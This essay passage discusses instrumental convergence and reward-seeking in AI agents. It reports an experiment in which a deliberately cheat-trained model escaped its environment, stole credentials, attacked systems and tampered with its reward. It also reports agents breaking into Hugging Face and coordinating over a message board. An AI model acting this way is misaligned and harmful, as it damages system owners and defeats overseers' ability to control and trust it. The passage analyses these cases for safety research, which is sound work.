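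Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model, which they called Hacker-Opus, on many tasks where it could earn rewards by fooling the checks. They wanted to find out what bad training does. The researchers consider this a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run in which the developer made little effort to prevent cheating.

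In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole login details and attacked computer systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Unlike ROME's mining, the theft had an obvious purpose, because the answer key would improve the model's score.

This suggests that training for results can make a model more likely to seize access if the training also rewards cheating. The OLMo-3 result is consistent with this, because correct answers to maths problems are much harder to fake. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. Hacker-Opus was a larger model that could act in simulated computer systems, while OLMo-3 only answered written questions.

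Tangermann reports that Hacker-Opus also gave dangerous advice about weapons when a researcher asked, which did not help it get a better score. The training seems to have weakened the model's restraint in general as well as teaching it useful ways to cheat, so some of its thefts may have resulted as much from weaker restraint as from better planning.

### What the agents in the July 2026 incident wanted

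In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scoring them, rather than to steal the answers.

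Researchers at OpenAI use the term reward-seeking for behaviour of this kind, in which a model forms a picture of its grader and does what it thinks the grader rewards. Their definition covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means of avoiding changes to their goals or gaining influence later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that today's models probably want approval for its own sake.

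That distinction affects how much an agent will take. An agent that wants influence in the distant future could use almost any amount of computing power, while one that wants a high score on today's test has little use for more once it has the score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly notes that many agents of this second kind would be satisfied with modest resources, and that separate copies generally don't share a goal, since each cares about its own reward. It still expects far more capable agents of this kind to pose an enormous risk.

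Commentators who had long warned about convergence believed their predictions had come true. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that METR's findings matched earlier predictions in more ways than he had thought possible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say that groups of agents worked together that summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

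The incident shows agents seeking access and information that nobody had offered them, apparently as a means to something else. It can't show that agents with different goals converge on this behavior, because these agents were taking the same kind of test and seem to have wanted much the same thing. They also shared a message board, so one agent's idea could spread to the rest, and their similar behavior isn't evidence that each came up with the idea independently.

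Narrow pursuit of a task explains these events at least as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discussed separate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

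This explanation doesn't exclude instrumental reasoning, since an agent with a narrow task still reasons from ends to means. But such an agent should take what the task needs and stop when it is done, whereas an agent with a far-reaching goal should gather more than it needs now and keep the excess for later tasks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* expresses doubt that language models have such far-reaching goals, because they readily change their aims with the context, while arguments for convergence usually assume a single overriding goal.

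An agent that breaks into a computer harms the owner even if its aim is narrow. A narrow aim does limit how much an agent is likely to accumulate, unless the task is very long or has no natural end. Maximising a company's profits for ten years, for example, could be a narrow task, but an agent could still have a use for every resource it could find.

### Does the concept predict anything?

In October 2026, Arepo argued in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the idea gets too much credit. Arepo compares it to other sweeping predictions that people made before they had data, which have seldom turned out well. Arepo also thinks its definition has been so unclear that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world, and that even on the most charitable reading it predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. Arepo criticises writers who used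 the idea to interpret the Hugging Face attack, and wants a framework better supported by evidence.

The complaint that the idea of convergence is murky has some force, because Bostrom's definition refers to many goals and circumstances without specifying how many. A supporter can count an agent that seizes a server as evidence of convergence, and can say that an agent that leaves the server alone wasn't capable enough or had one of the exceptional goals. The theorems about reward functions are far more exact, but they count possible goals and don't show which ones real systems have.

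However, a theory can be useful without predicting what each agent will do. Economists can predict that people will buy less of something when its price rises, even if they can't predict what a particular person will buy tomorrow. The convergence argument likewise implies that agents will seek a resource more often when it helps them more. *Instrumental Choices* could have contradicted this, but it found that shortcuts nearly disappeared when they stopped being useful.

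This answers only part of Arepo's objection, because almost any theory of goal-directed agents would predict the same result. Convergence makes the more specific claim that agents with different goals will seek the same resources. Researchers could test this by giving agents 20 unrelated tasks, each with the same spare credits available. In half of the runs the credits could help with later work, and in the rest they would expire unused. If convergence holds, agents on most of the tasks should take more credits than they immediately need when the extra could help later, and leave the extra alone when it would expire. If agents take only what they are short of, as GLM-5.1 did, narrow task pursuit would be the better explanation.
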